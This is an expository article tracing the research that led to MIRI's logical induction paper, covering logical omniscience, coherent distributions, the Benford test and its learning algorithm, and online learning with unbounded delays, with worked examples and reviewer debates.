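# The papers that led to logical induction: the Benford test, online learning with unbounded delays, and inductive coherence

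## Probabilities for claims that could be proved: the problem before 2015

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a claim is true when the answer already follows from what someone accepts but nobody has worked it out. A programmer who has read a program's source code without running it is logically uncertain about its output, and a mathematician is similarly uncertain about an unproved conjecture. In 2015 and 2016 a small group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote a series of papers on how to give such claims sensible probabilities. Three of them prepared the way for a fourth, on logical induction. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how a program can learn how often claims of one kind are true, and a companion paper on online learning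 extended that idea. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with logical relations between claims, such as the fact that a program cannot output both an odd number and an even one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, September 2016) obtained both abilities from a single condition.

### A late digit of pi

The definition of pi determines whether its 10^100th decimal digit is a 7, and a short program could compute the digit, but it would take longer to run than anyone could wait. Asked for a probability, most people would say one in ten. Nate Soares of MIRI endorsed that answer in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016), writing that someone who has observed, but not proved, that the digits of pi tend to be evenly spread should give a 7 a probability of roughly 10%.

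This differs from uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight, because enough thinking would reveal the digit without any new observation of the world, while no amount of thinking would reveal the coin. Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well but doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. *Logical Induction* gives a short argument for this. Suppose the digit is a 7. The claim is then a theorem, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone who obeys them must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the negation of the claim is a theorem, and by the same reasoning the claim must have probability 0, so the laws rule out a probability of 10 percent in both cases.

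This difficulty is known as logical omniscience, because probability theory assumes a reasoner who already believes every consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners do not meet this assumption. Mersenne, for example, believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime, which a proof of 1903 showed to be false. The logician Haim Gaifman observed that this belief, together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, implied that 0 = 1. Soares gives an everyday example of the problem, in which a program has to choose between quicksort and mergesort to sort a particular dataset. Running both would show which takes less computation, but would defeat the purpose of choosing.

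The usual defence of the probability axioms makes the problem worse. It says that anyone who violates them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookie can make such a book just by knowing one logical fact that the other party does not, so only the logically omniscient are safe. Ian Hacking (in 1967) and others had proposed enforcing the rule about implications only once someone has proved the implication. This removes the contradiction but leaves open what probability to assign before there is a proof, which is the only situation that matters for the digit of pi.

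### Coherent distributions

The logicians' version of a probability distribution assigns numbers directly to sentences. Fix a theory T strong enough to describe computations, for example Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A function P that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent if it obeys two rules:

1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

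Other familiar laws follow. For example, P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true and "φ or not φ" is a theorem.

When a program halts with some output, the step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof that it gives that output. Every true sentence of the form "program f outputs x" is therefore a theorem, and the first of these rules fixes its probability at 1. No program can compute a coherent distribution, because it would have to separate all the provable sentences of arithmetic from all the refutable ones, and no algorithm can do that.

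Coherence allows uncertainty only about sentences that T neither proves nor refutes, which doesn't help with claims that could be proved. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided in this way. Adding such a sentence or its negation as a new axiom, and repeating this until the theory decides everything, gives a complete consistent extension of T. There are infinitely many of these extensions. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, showed that every coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of them, with P(φ) equal to the total weight of those in which φ is true. An undecidable sentence can thus have probability 0.3, if the extensions containing it carry 30% of the weight. But T already decides the 10^100th digit of pi, so all the extensions agree about it, and no choice of weights will give "it is a 7" a probability of 0.1.

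In "Inductive Coherence", Garrabrant and colleagues therefore interpret a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge someone would reach after thinking forever. That is a reasonable end point for beliefs, but someone who has to answer today needs a description of the beliefs held before reaching it.

### Approximation schemes, and why the limit is not enough

Abram Demski proposed computing a sequence of guesses. An approximation scheme is a program M that takes a stage number n and a sentence φ and returns a fraction M_n(φ) between 0 and 1. Later stages represent more time spent thinking. The scheme approximates a distribution P if, for every sentence φ, the values M_n(φ) tend to P(φ) as n grows.

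Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) described a coherent distribution, built from theories that grow by one random sentence at a time, and a program that approximates it. The program cannot verify that a random theory is consistent, so it searches for a contradiction for a limited time and raises the limit on every round. Since any contradiction turns up after some finite search, the share of inconsistent theories in the sample shrinks towards zero. The approximation was a real gain because some distributions with several good properties don't permit one. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed such a distribution in 2013, and Will Sawin and Demski showed in the same year that no program can approximate it.

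Demski also noted that, under his distribution, the probability of a general law need not approach 1 as more and more of its instances turn out true. Gaifman had asked for this convergence in 1964, but no computable approximation scheme can be both coherent in the limit and inductive in Gaifman's sense.

A more serious weakness is that convergence constrains only the limit of each sequence of probabilities, and not the values at earlier stages. A scheme could give "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" probability 0.99 until it computes the digit, and the correct value of 0 or 1 from then on. If it treated the other nine possible digits in the same way, its probabilities for ten mutually exclusive claims would add up to 9.9 for an astronomically long time. The probabilities could thus be unreasonable until the scheme proves or refutes each claim, after which a probability is no longer of any use.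 Demski's approach requires M_n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less, but this changes little, because the values before the proof remain unconstrained.

Demski's own program behaves better than this imaginary one. If the proof of a statement is too long to find in the time available, the program treats the statement like an unprovable one and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the evidence. Demski expected the probability of a general law to "tend to rise" as the program finds more of its instances to be true, but said he could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation process. The interim probabilities might therefore be sensible, but no one had proved this, and there was no agreement on exactly what to prove.

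### Two different limits

Part of the trouble is that "in the limit" can mean two things. *Logical Induction* describes a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Each day, a reasoner fills in that day's column with probabilities.

One limit is taken along a single row, where the sentence stays the same and the reasoner reconsiders it at ever later stages. Demski's work uses this limit. The other is taken along the diagonal, where the reasoner judges the first sentence of a list at stage one, the second at stage two, and so on, so each judgement is about a new sentence.

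An example from MIRI's *New paper*, the September 2016 announcement of logical induction, keeps the two apart. Let φ_n be the claim "the Ackermann(n, n)th decimal digit of pi is a 7", where the Ackermann function is one that grows extremely fast. Each φ_n takes very little time to write down, and the time needed to decide it soon exceeds anything available on day n. For a good approximation scheme one would want both of these:

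- for each fixed n, M_k(φ_n) tends to 0 or 1 as k grows;
- M_n(φ_n) tends to 0.1 as n grows.

The two demands do not conflict, because the scheme eventually learns every digit even though, at any given moment, it cannot yet compute the digit it must judge next. The value 0.1 presumes that these late digits are evenly spread and hard to predict, which everyone expects but nobody had proved at the time. A scheme can meet the first demand and fail the second completely, as the scheme that assigns 0.99 does.

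In the paper on the Benford test, Garrabrant and colleagues studied the probabilities assigned to a series of claims when there is little time to work on each one. They argued that if a claim belongs to a class of claims that have been true 25% of the time, a quick estimate of its probability should be close to 0.25. Following a single claim's probability as computation continues doesn't show the benefit of this, since that probability ends at 0 or 1 anyway.

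### Two properties, and a criterion that gives both

Soares wrote in April 2016 that, without probability theory to guide them on what the values on the diagonal should look like, researchers could only list properties that seem desirable and find out which are possible. He named two desirable properties.

A good reasoner should notice logical relations between claims before it can prove or refute the claims themselves. For example, before running a program, it should recognise that "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" exclude each other, and give them probabilities that add up to at most 1. It should also notice how often claims of a given kind are true, and use that frequency when it knows nothing more specific, as with the 10% for a digit of pi.

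Both ideas were old. I. J. Good had suggested a weakened form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and the demand about frequencies goes back at least to Leonard Savage in 1967. A scheme can have one property without the other. For example, it could put probability 1 on "the digit is a 0" and probability 0 on each of the other nine digits. The ten probabilities would add up to 1, but the scheme would be far too confident. Frequencies give no guidance about claims that belong to no class with a stable rate of truth, although such claims can still be logically related, as "odd" and "even" exclude each other. MIRI had by then found a method for achieving each property, but the two methods proved hard to combine.

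The criterion that combined them is stated in terms of a stock market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) later gave a compact version. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day. The price of a sentence is the reasoner's current probability for it, and a share pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, and a computer must be able to produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, under all truth assignments consistent with the sentences proved so far, are bounded below but not above over time. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

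Suppose a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. It would have only a limited sum at risk until the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents every day afterwards, so this market is not a logical inductor. The criterion is a version of the Dutch book argument that considers only bookies who use efficient methods. A bookie who happens to know a single unproved fact can still win a bet without violating the criterion, but no efficient method may win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in *Logical Induction* that a computable market meeting this criterion exists for any theorem prover, though their algorithm is far too slow to use.

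### Garrabrant and Demski, 2013 to 2014

The work that led to that criterion began with a chance meeting. Garrabrant recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that in 2013 he was looking for a way to merge different probabilities for the same event, so that an agent could cope when two claims it had treated as separate turned out to be logically equivalent. He proposed repeatedly finding sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but do not, and shifting those probabilities towards agreement. He conjectured, but had not proved, that this process converges to a particular distribution over complete theories.

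In December 2013 Garrabrant described this to Demski, whom he knew only as a clever member of his local meetup for readers of the web forum Less Wrong. Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem. Demski replied that the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own. Garrabrant later concluded that Demski "was right and his proposal was better". In April 2014 the two started the first MIRIx, a local workshop group connected with MIRI, to study the question.

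They soon gave up the proposal because learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability it assigned to B. Ordinary conditioning on "A implies B" never lowers the probability of B. Since B entails "A implies B", the probability of B given "A implies B" is P(B) divided by P(A implies B), which is at least P(B).

In August 2014 they took the abandoned idea to MIRI anyway and discussed it with Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. At some point they talked about giving probability 1/10 to the claim that a sufficiently late digit of pi is a 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project to the group in Los Angeles, which he called the Benford test. The goal was to find an algorithm that learns the right frequency for sentences whose truth values look random to any algorithm that runs quickly enough. The group worked on it for about six months and repeatedly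 failed. In January 2015, while they were still looking, MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented a survey of the field by Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote in the abstract that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists".

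## 2015: the Benford test and an algorithm that passes it

Later in 2015, the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) described a failed attempt modelled on Solomonoff induction, a general method for predicting sequences, and then an algorithm that passes the Benford test. Garrabrant and colleagues published the working algorithm as a preprint the same year.

The paper's setting differs a little from an approximation scheme. It numbers all the sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as φ_1, φ_2 and so on. A program M takes a number N and outputs a single probability M(N) for φ_N within a time limit that depends on N. It never revisits a sentence. The limit as N grows is therefore taken along the diagonal, with the sentence and the time allowed changing together. In Garrabrant's description, which MIRI quoted when it announced the paper,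 the machine gets harder and harder questions as it gets more time to think.

### First digits of very large numbers

The Benford test supplies such questions. It uses a function written 3↑^n k, which grows extremely fast. With one arrow, 3↑^1 k is just 3^k. For more arrows there are two rules:

- 3↑^n 1 = 3
- 3↑^n k = 3↑^(n−1) (3↑^n (k−1))

Each additional arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑^2 k is a tower of k threes, each the exponent of the one below. The test uses the sequence 3↑^n 3. The first term is 27 and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

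Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers the leading digit d occurs with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). A 1 comes first about 30% of the time, a 2 about 18% and a 9 about 5%. This can be proved for the powers of 3. The number 3^k begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k·log10(3) is less than log10(2), which is about 0.30103. Since log10(3) is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k runs through the whole numbers, so 30.1% of them fall below log10(2).

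Every 3↑^n 3 is a power of 3, but from n = 3 onwards the exponent is so large that nobody can find the fractional part of the number's base-10 logarithm, which determines its first digit. Someone who has to quickly give a probability for "the first digit of 3↑^3 3 is a 1" can do no better than treat the number as a typical power of 3 and answer log10(2), or about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if the probabilities it gives to the sentences "the first digit of 3↑^n 3 is a 1" tend to log10(2) as n grows.

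The program has to answer within a time proportional to T(N)·N^4·log T(N), where T can be any increasing function that lies between N and 3↑^k N for some fixed k. No such T allows enough time to compute the later digits, because the number of arrows in the sentences keeps growing while k stays the same.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* used an earlier version of the test with Ackermann numbers, which begin with a 1 whenever n is a power of 10. Garrabrant switched to 3↑^n 3 so that 0.301 would be the reasonable answer every time.

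### Irreducible patterns

A program that outputs 0.30103 for every sentence passes the Benford test without learning anything. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore asked for an algorithm that finds the right frequency for every class of sentences like the Benford sentences, without knowing the classes in advance.

A stable frequency is not enough to make a class suitable. Half of the sentences "1 is even", "2 is even", "3 is even" and so on are true, but 0.5 is a poor probability for any of them, because a glance at the last digit gives the answer. The overall frequency is the best available probability only when no quick test can pick out a subclass with a different one. An irreducible pattern with probability p is a class that meets this condition. Formally, it is an infinite set S of sentence numbers with three properties:

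1. ZFC proves or disproves φ_N for every N in S.
2. Some program recognises the members of S within time T(N).
3. There is a constant c such that |r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m for every test W and every m ≥ 3 for which W selects at least m members of S.

A test W is a program that accepts or rejects N within time T(N), and k(W) is its length in bits. The frequency r(m, W) is the share of provable sentences among the first m members of S that W selects. The time limit is essential because a test without one could search for proofs and select only the true sentences.

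The bound in the third condition is based on how real coins behave. After m flips, the observed frequency of heads is typically off by something on the order of 1/√m. But the condition must hold at every m, and in an infinite run of flips the error exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√m infinitely often. The law of the iterated logarithm shows that the largest errors that keep recurring are a constant times √(log log m)/√m. If the bound shrank any faster, real coin flips would fail the test.

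The factor k(W) loosens the bound for longer programs, because there are so many of them that some will select a lopsided set of flips by chance. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, with this factor, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1 if independent flips of a coin with bias p decided which sentences in S are provable. In their proof, the chance that a given program of at least k bits breaks the bound is at most ε^k, where ε can be made as small as one likes by choosing a large enough c. Fewer than 4^k programs have between k and 2k bits, so the chance that any of them breaks the bound is at most (4ε)^k. Adding this up for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on covers every program, and the total tends to 0 as c grows.

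A program passes the generalised Benford test if, for every irreducible pattern with probability p, M(N) tends to p along that pattern. The test is not limited to first digits or to the number 0.301.

### The algorithm

The algorithm is called A_{L,T}, after a theorem prover L and the time limit T. To judge φ_N, it looks for a reference class, a class of similar cases whose record can serve as a guide. A program X defines the class, and a program Y defines a possible objection to it, a subclass in which the frequency may differ. For both X and Y, the algorithm tries every program shorter than log N bits that accepts N within time T(N), so φ_N always belongs to both the class and the subclass.

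For each pair of programs it goes through the numbers from 1 to N and keeps those that X and Y both accept. It runs L on each of these sentences for time T(N), counts the proofs and disproofs, and stops at the first sentence that L fails to settle. Q_N(X, Y) is the number of settled sentences and F_N(X, Y) is the fraction of them that L proved. The algorithm then gives each candidate probability P, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N, a score in which lower is better:

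B_N(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F_N(X, Y) − P| · √Q_N(X, Y) / (K(Y) · √(log log Q_N(X, Y))) )

K is the length of a program in bits. The second term rearranges the bound from the definition of an irreducible pattern. As cases accumulate, it stays bounded if P is the right frequency and grows almost as fast as √Q if P is wrong. Dividing by K(Y) gives less weight to contrived objections. The first term, K(X), penalises contrived reference classes, because a long enough program could construct a class to fit almost any P.

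The output is the P that achieves

min over P of max over Y of min over X of B_N(X, Y, P).

For each P and each objection Y, the algorithm finds the lowest score among the reference classes X. P's rating is the highest of these lowest scores across all objections, and the algorithm returns the P with the best rating. In the line-by-line listing in *Asymptotic logical uncertainty a Benford learner*, ties go to the smallest P.

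The loops run for at most N^4 rounds, because there are about N candidates for P, fewer than N programs in each of the two roles, and up to N sentences to check for each combination. Simulating a program for T(N) steps takes time proportional to T(N)·log T(N). The total running time is therefore T(N)·N^4·log T(N), which equals the test's limit.

To see how evidence builds up, suppose that X has 20 bits, Y has 10 bits, the observed frequency is 0.301 and the logarithms are natural. The table gives the score of the wrong answer P = 0.5 for these made-up numbers.

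| Settled cases | Second term for P = 0.5 | Score for P = 0.5 | Score for P = 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 100,000,000 | about 117 | about 117 | 20 |

After a million cases, the second term for 0.5 is still below the 20 bits of X, so 0.5 scores no worse than 0.301. The term passes 20 at about 2.7 million cases, and after a hundred million, 0.5 scores far worse. If this were the only pair of programs, the tie rule would make the algorithm return 0 after a million cases, because even P = 0 has a second term of about 19, which is below 20. After a hundred million cases, it would return about 0.267.

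### Why the algorithm converges

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises it. The proof relies on the algorithm trying Z in both roles once N is large enough.

The first lemma uses Z as the reference class and shows that some P very close to p always has a low score. This P is p rounded down to a multiple of 1/N. Any objection Y selects a subclass of S, and by the definition of an irreducible pattern, the frequency in that subclass stays close to p. The second term of the score therefore stays below a constant C = K(Z) + c, which does not depend on N. K(Z) is also below C, so the whole score is below C. The preprint mistakenly has B_N(Z, Y, P) > C at this step; the sign should be <.

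The second lemma uses Z as the objection and shows that any P at least ε away from p eventually scores C or more. A reference class X with C bits or more scores at least C from its length alone, so only finitely many shorter programs remain. Some of these share only finitely many sentences with S, and they are ruled out for large N because they no longer accept N. For each of the others, the sentences common to X and Z form a subclass of S whose frequency tends to p. The gap between this frequency and P therefore stays close to ε or larger while the number of settled cases grows, so the second term eventually exceeds C.

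For large N, then, some P near p scores below C, while every P further than ε from p scores at least C. The algorithm picks the P with the lowest score, so its answer is within ε of p. Since this holds for any ε > 0, A_{L,T} passes the generalised Benford test.

### Slow evidence and undecided sentences

This theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but applying it to the original Benford sentences requires assuming that the first digits of 3↑^n 3 follow Benford's law and look random to every quick test. Nobody has proved even the first part. In the 2016 conference version, Garrabrant and colleagues call the conjecture likely and "not too important", since any other sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys the law would serve as an example.

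The speed of learning is a more serious limitation. The theorem gives no estimate of how large N must be, and for the Benford sentences it would have to be absurdly large. Unless there is a shortcut, settling a million of them would require a time limit comparable to 3↑^1,000,000 3, whereas T(N) is at most 3↑^k N for a fixed k. So far people have settled only the first two sentences, which are both false because the leading digits are 2 and 7. "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" describes the run time as impractical and presents the algorithm to show that the property is achievable.

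Another problem is that the algorithm stops counting at the first unsettled sentence in a class. If ZFC neither proves nor disproves the fifth sentence, the count stays at four forever, and the algorithm learns nothing more from that class. The rule exists to prevent bias. If the true sentences in a class had short proofs and the false ones only long disproofs, the prover would at any given moment have settled mostly true ones, so counting all the settled sentences would overstate how often sentences in the class are true.

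*Benford test with gaps*, a later forum post, proposes a test for such classes. The sentences now behave as if each were true with probability p, false with probability q, and undecidable otherwise. A program passes if its probabilities approach the interval from p to 1 − q. The lower end corresponds to treating all undecidable sentences as false, and the upper end to treating them all as true.

No program can always converge to p/(p + q), the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences, though this may seem a more natural target. Suppose that a third of the sentences are true, a third false and a third undecidable, so that the target is 1/2. Now make the undecidable sentences depend on the program M: if the nth sentence was undecidable, it becomes true if M gives probabilities below 3/5 at least n times. If M does this only finitely often, only finitely many undecidable sentences become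 true and the target is still 1/2. M cannot converge to 1/2, because it would then go below 3/5 infinitely often. If M does go below 3/5 infinitely often, all the undecidable sentences become true and the target is 2/3, but M cannot converge to 2/3 while repeatedly going below 3/5.

The post's author knew of no algorithm that passes even the weaker test with the interval. Every known method of passing the ordinary Benford test relied on stopping at an undecided sentence, which appeared to interfere with coherence.

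### Adding coherence

The Benford paper does not attempt coherence, but the preprint ends by asking whether coherence can be added. M gives each sentence only one probability, so the preprint uses double negations to ask about the same claim repeatedly with more time: ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on. These sentences are all equivalent, but each has a higher number than the last. M converges on ψ if its probabilities along this sequence have a limit.

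If ψ is provable, the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so A_{L,T} converges to 1. If ψ is disprovable, A_{L,T} converges to 0. If ψ is undecidable, it is unclear whether A_{L,T} converges. Question 6.3 is whether some program passes the generalised Benford test and also converges on every sentence. Question 6.5 is whether some program does both and has limits that form a coherent distribution.

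The two demands do not contradict each other. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out that irreducible patterns contain only decidable sentences, while the rest of the problem concerns only undecidable ones. But an algorithm cannot simply apply a separate method to each kind, because no program can tell in general which sentences are undecidable. In April 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues still wrote in *Inductive Coherence* that it was not clear how to reconcile the two frameworks.

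Five months later, in *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices of a logical inductor converge for every sentence and that the limits are coherent. Their theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies states that if a quickly computable sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. A logical inductor therefore passes the original Benford test if a suitable conjecture about the digits of 3↑^n 3 holds.

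This answers both questions positively in spirit, though not as worded. The questions concern a program that gives each sentence one probability within a fixed time limit, whereas a logical inductor revises its prices every day. "Pseudorandom" also means something different from "irreducible". There was no standard definition to adopt. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) wrote that they knew of no satisfactory definition of randomness relative to limited computing resources.

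*Logical Induction* uses weightings as tests. A weighting gives each sentence in the sequence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every weighting that an efficient program can generate from the market's prices. The tests for an irreducible pattern instead accept or reject each sentence, have the time limit T(N), and make no special reference to the algorithm's own probabilities. The new definition also drops the bound on the rate of convergence, so it admits sequences that are not irreducible patterns because their frequency approaches p more slowly than a coin's would.

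Weightings can depend on prices because traders' orders can. If the price of the nth sentence on day n were below p by some fixed margin infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days while limiting the number of unsettled shares it held at any one time. Its purchases would themselves be a weighting, so a fraction p of its shares would pay out in the long run. Since it would have paid less than p for each share, it would profit without limit, which no trader can do against a logical inductor. The theorem covers only decidable sentences, however, so it does not establish whether a logical inductor passes the Benford test with gaps.

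## April 2016: predicting computations whose results arrive ever later

Before Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the Benford test, he tried one that selects programs by their past record. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post from June 2015, describes this attempt. The algorithm runs a slow computation E and collects the first n bits it outputs. It then draws random programs, with a preference for short ones, until one reproduces all n bits within a time limit. It uses that program to guess a much later bit.

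Garrabrant had reason to expect the algorithm to succeed. If a program gives poor probabilities to the Benford sentences, a slightly longer program could give them probability log10(2) and copy the original everywhere else. The longer program would be more likely to match the record, and its advantage would grow with every new case until it outweighed the extra length. But the algorithm selects programs for matching the whole record at once, which isn't the same as giving each bit the right probability.

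A post of July 2015 in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, "Concrete Failure of the Solomonoff Approach", shows the difference. Let f be a function whose nth bit takes 2^n steps to compute and, to any faster program, looks like a flip of a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. Define E as follows, where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

- E(2k) = f(2k)
- E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k)

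A program that may spend only k² steps on bit k should give an even-numbered bit probability 1/3 of being 1, and an odd-numbered bit probability 2 · 1/3 · 2/3, or 4/9.

The predictions go wrong at bit 10^k. By then a program has time to compute f(2k+1), and it has already guessed E(2k+1). If that guess was right, the two values together determine f(10^k). If it was wrong, the program has already failed to match the record, so it loses nothing by assuming the guess was right. The programs that do best therefore repeat their old guess when f(2k+1) is 0 and reverse it when f(2k+1) is 1. They output 1 with probability 4/9 or 5/9, but the correct probability is 1/3.

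The programs gain by linking two predictions while the result of the earlier one is still unknown. Garrabrant believed that any method that scores programs by how many answers they get right, and samples them by score and complexity, would fail the Benford test in this way. He had not proved this, even for his own algorithm on the full list of sentences. MIRI later named the July post and another, "The Entangled Benford Test", as groundwork for an April 2016 paper on delayed results.

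### Forecasters and delayed results

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* moves the problem into online learning, the study of predictors that learn as they go. A forecaster is a rule that uses the observations so far to make a prediction, or abstains. If it outputs a prediction y_n of an outcome x_n at step n, it incurs a loss L(x_n, y_n). The outcome is revealed only later, if at all, and the delays can grow without limit. The learner has a possibly infinite list of forecasters and must decide at each step which to follow.

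An expert reviewer objected in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that the learner has no information about what kind of computation it is predicting. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the reviews while considering a grant to MIRI. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied by describing the intended use. In this imagined setup, every possible program runs side by side and each result is announced as it occurs, for example that machine 37 has just halted at time 10^19 with output 1. The learner sees the machine's number, the time and the output, and has to predict machines that will halt much later. Most of these machines follow no pattern it could learn, so a forecaster may specialise in a few and abstain on the rest.

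For most of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the outcomes are random. The best prediction is then the one a Bayes-optimal forecaster makes, which minimises the expected loss given the observations so far. They also require the loss to be strongly convex, so that a prediction at distance d from the best one has an expected loss at least (ρ/2)·d² higher, for some constant ρ > 0. Squared error, (x − y)², meets this condition with ρ = 2.

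The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in hindsight. A good learner's average regret, its regret per prediction, should tend to 0.

### An environment that defeats regret

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an environment, P#, in which this is impossible. Fair coin flips set the outcomes, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The kth flip sets the outcome for 10^(k−1) predictions in a row, and its result arrives only after the last of them. Under squared error, the Bayes-optimal forecaster always predicts 0.5 and loses 0.25 each time. A "gambler" that always predicts 1 loses nothing when a coin lands heads, and 1 per prediction when it lands tails.

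| Coin | Predictions of this coin | Predictions so far | Total loss of "always 0.5" | Most that "always 1" can have lost if this coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 111 | 27.75 | 11 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |

If the fourth coin lands heads, "always 1" is ahead by at least 166.75, or 15% of the largest possible loss, even if the first three coins all landed tails. If the fourth coin lands tails, "always 1" has a loss of at least 1,000 and is far behind. The fifth coin counts for 10,000 predictions and can reverse the order again. The lead keeps changing because predictions about the newest coin always make up about nine tenths of the record.

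We now add the opposite gambler, "always 0". Any learner gives heads some average probability over its predictions of a coin. If that average is 0.5 or less and the coin lands heads, the learner loses an average of at least 0.25 per prediction on that coin and trails "always 1" by at least 12.5% of the number of predictions so far. (Garrabrant and colleagues give 15%, which is correct for "always 0.5" but slightly too high for a learner that guessed the earlier coins correctly.) If the average is 0.5 or more and the coin lands tails, the learner trails "always 0" by at least as much. Each coin has at least an even chance of putting the learner this far behind one of the two gamblers, so with probability 1 it falls this far behind infinitely often, and its average regret cannot tend to 0.

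A reviewer for Open Philanthropy called the impossibility trivial. If the result of step n takes about e^n steps to arrive, a learner at step T has seen only about log T results and cannot know which forecaster to follow. This holds if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But log T grows without limit, so if the outcomes were independent draws from one distribution, the learner would eventually find the better forecaster. P# causes trouble because it combines long delays with many predictions that are all right or all wrong together.

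Another reviewer doubted the example itself and believed that "always 0.5" has vanishing regret in expectation. This depends on whether one averages before or after choosing the best forecaster:

- **Average first.** Over all the ways four coins can land, "always 0.5" loses 277.75 and each gambler loses 555.5 on average. "Always 0.5" is the best of the three, so its regret is 0.
- **Choose first.** In every run of the coins, one of the gamblers is right about the fourth coin, and on average it loses 55.5 on the first three. The expected regret of "always 0.5" is therefore 277.75 − 55.5 = 222.25, about 20% of the 1,111 predictions. The share stays near 20% however many coins follow.

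The reviewer is right about the maximum of the expectations, but regret relative to the best forecaster in hindsight depends on the expectation of the maximum, which does not vanish. A learner also cannot calculate the maximum of the expectations from experience, because it sees only one run of the coins and doesn't know their probabilities. Soares did not answer this point, and wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review.

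### Exponential weights and decaying weights

The reviewer who had called the impossibility trivial also asked why the paper left out the simplest method, the exponentially weighted average. This method averages the forecasters' predictions, weighting each forecaster in proportion to e^(−η · total loss), for some learning rate η. Soares replied that P# was designed to make this method fail. If η is 0.1 and the fourth coin lands heads, the lead of at least 166.75 gives "always 1" more than ten million times the weight of "always 0.5". The average then predicts heads with near certainty 10,000 times in a row, for a coin that lands tails half the time.

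Giving later predictions less weight can remove the gamblers' advantage, but the right decay rate depends on the environment. If the loss at step n has weight 1/(10n), all the coins in P# have roughly equal weight, which is enough to fix the problem there. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same weighting fails in another environment, where the kth coin accounts for 10^(10^k) predictions. The sum of 1/n over a block of steps is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the last step to the first. For the kth coin this is proportional to 10^k, so each coin again has ten times the weight of the one before. A different decay rate could suit this environment, but choosing it would require knowing the environment in advance.

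Work on bandit algorithms, which learn only the loss of the action they took, is consistent with this. *No Weighted-Regret Learning* (2021) shows that two standard algorithms achieve vanishing weighted regret even when the delay at step t is of order t·log t. The delay in P# is never more than about 9t, which is within that range, but in the environment with 10^(10^k) predictions it reaches about t^10, which is far outside it.

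The same reviewer said that the paper had overlooked or misdescribed existing results on unbounded delays. One of these results guarantees vanishing average regret when the delays up to step t grow more slowly than t. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015) bounds regret by a constant times √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If each result in P# arrives one step after the last prediction of its coin, D is 505,606 after four coins. √D is then about 711, compared with 1,111 predictions, and the two keep growing in proportion, so the bound allows average regret to stay high.

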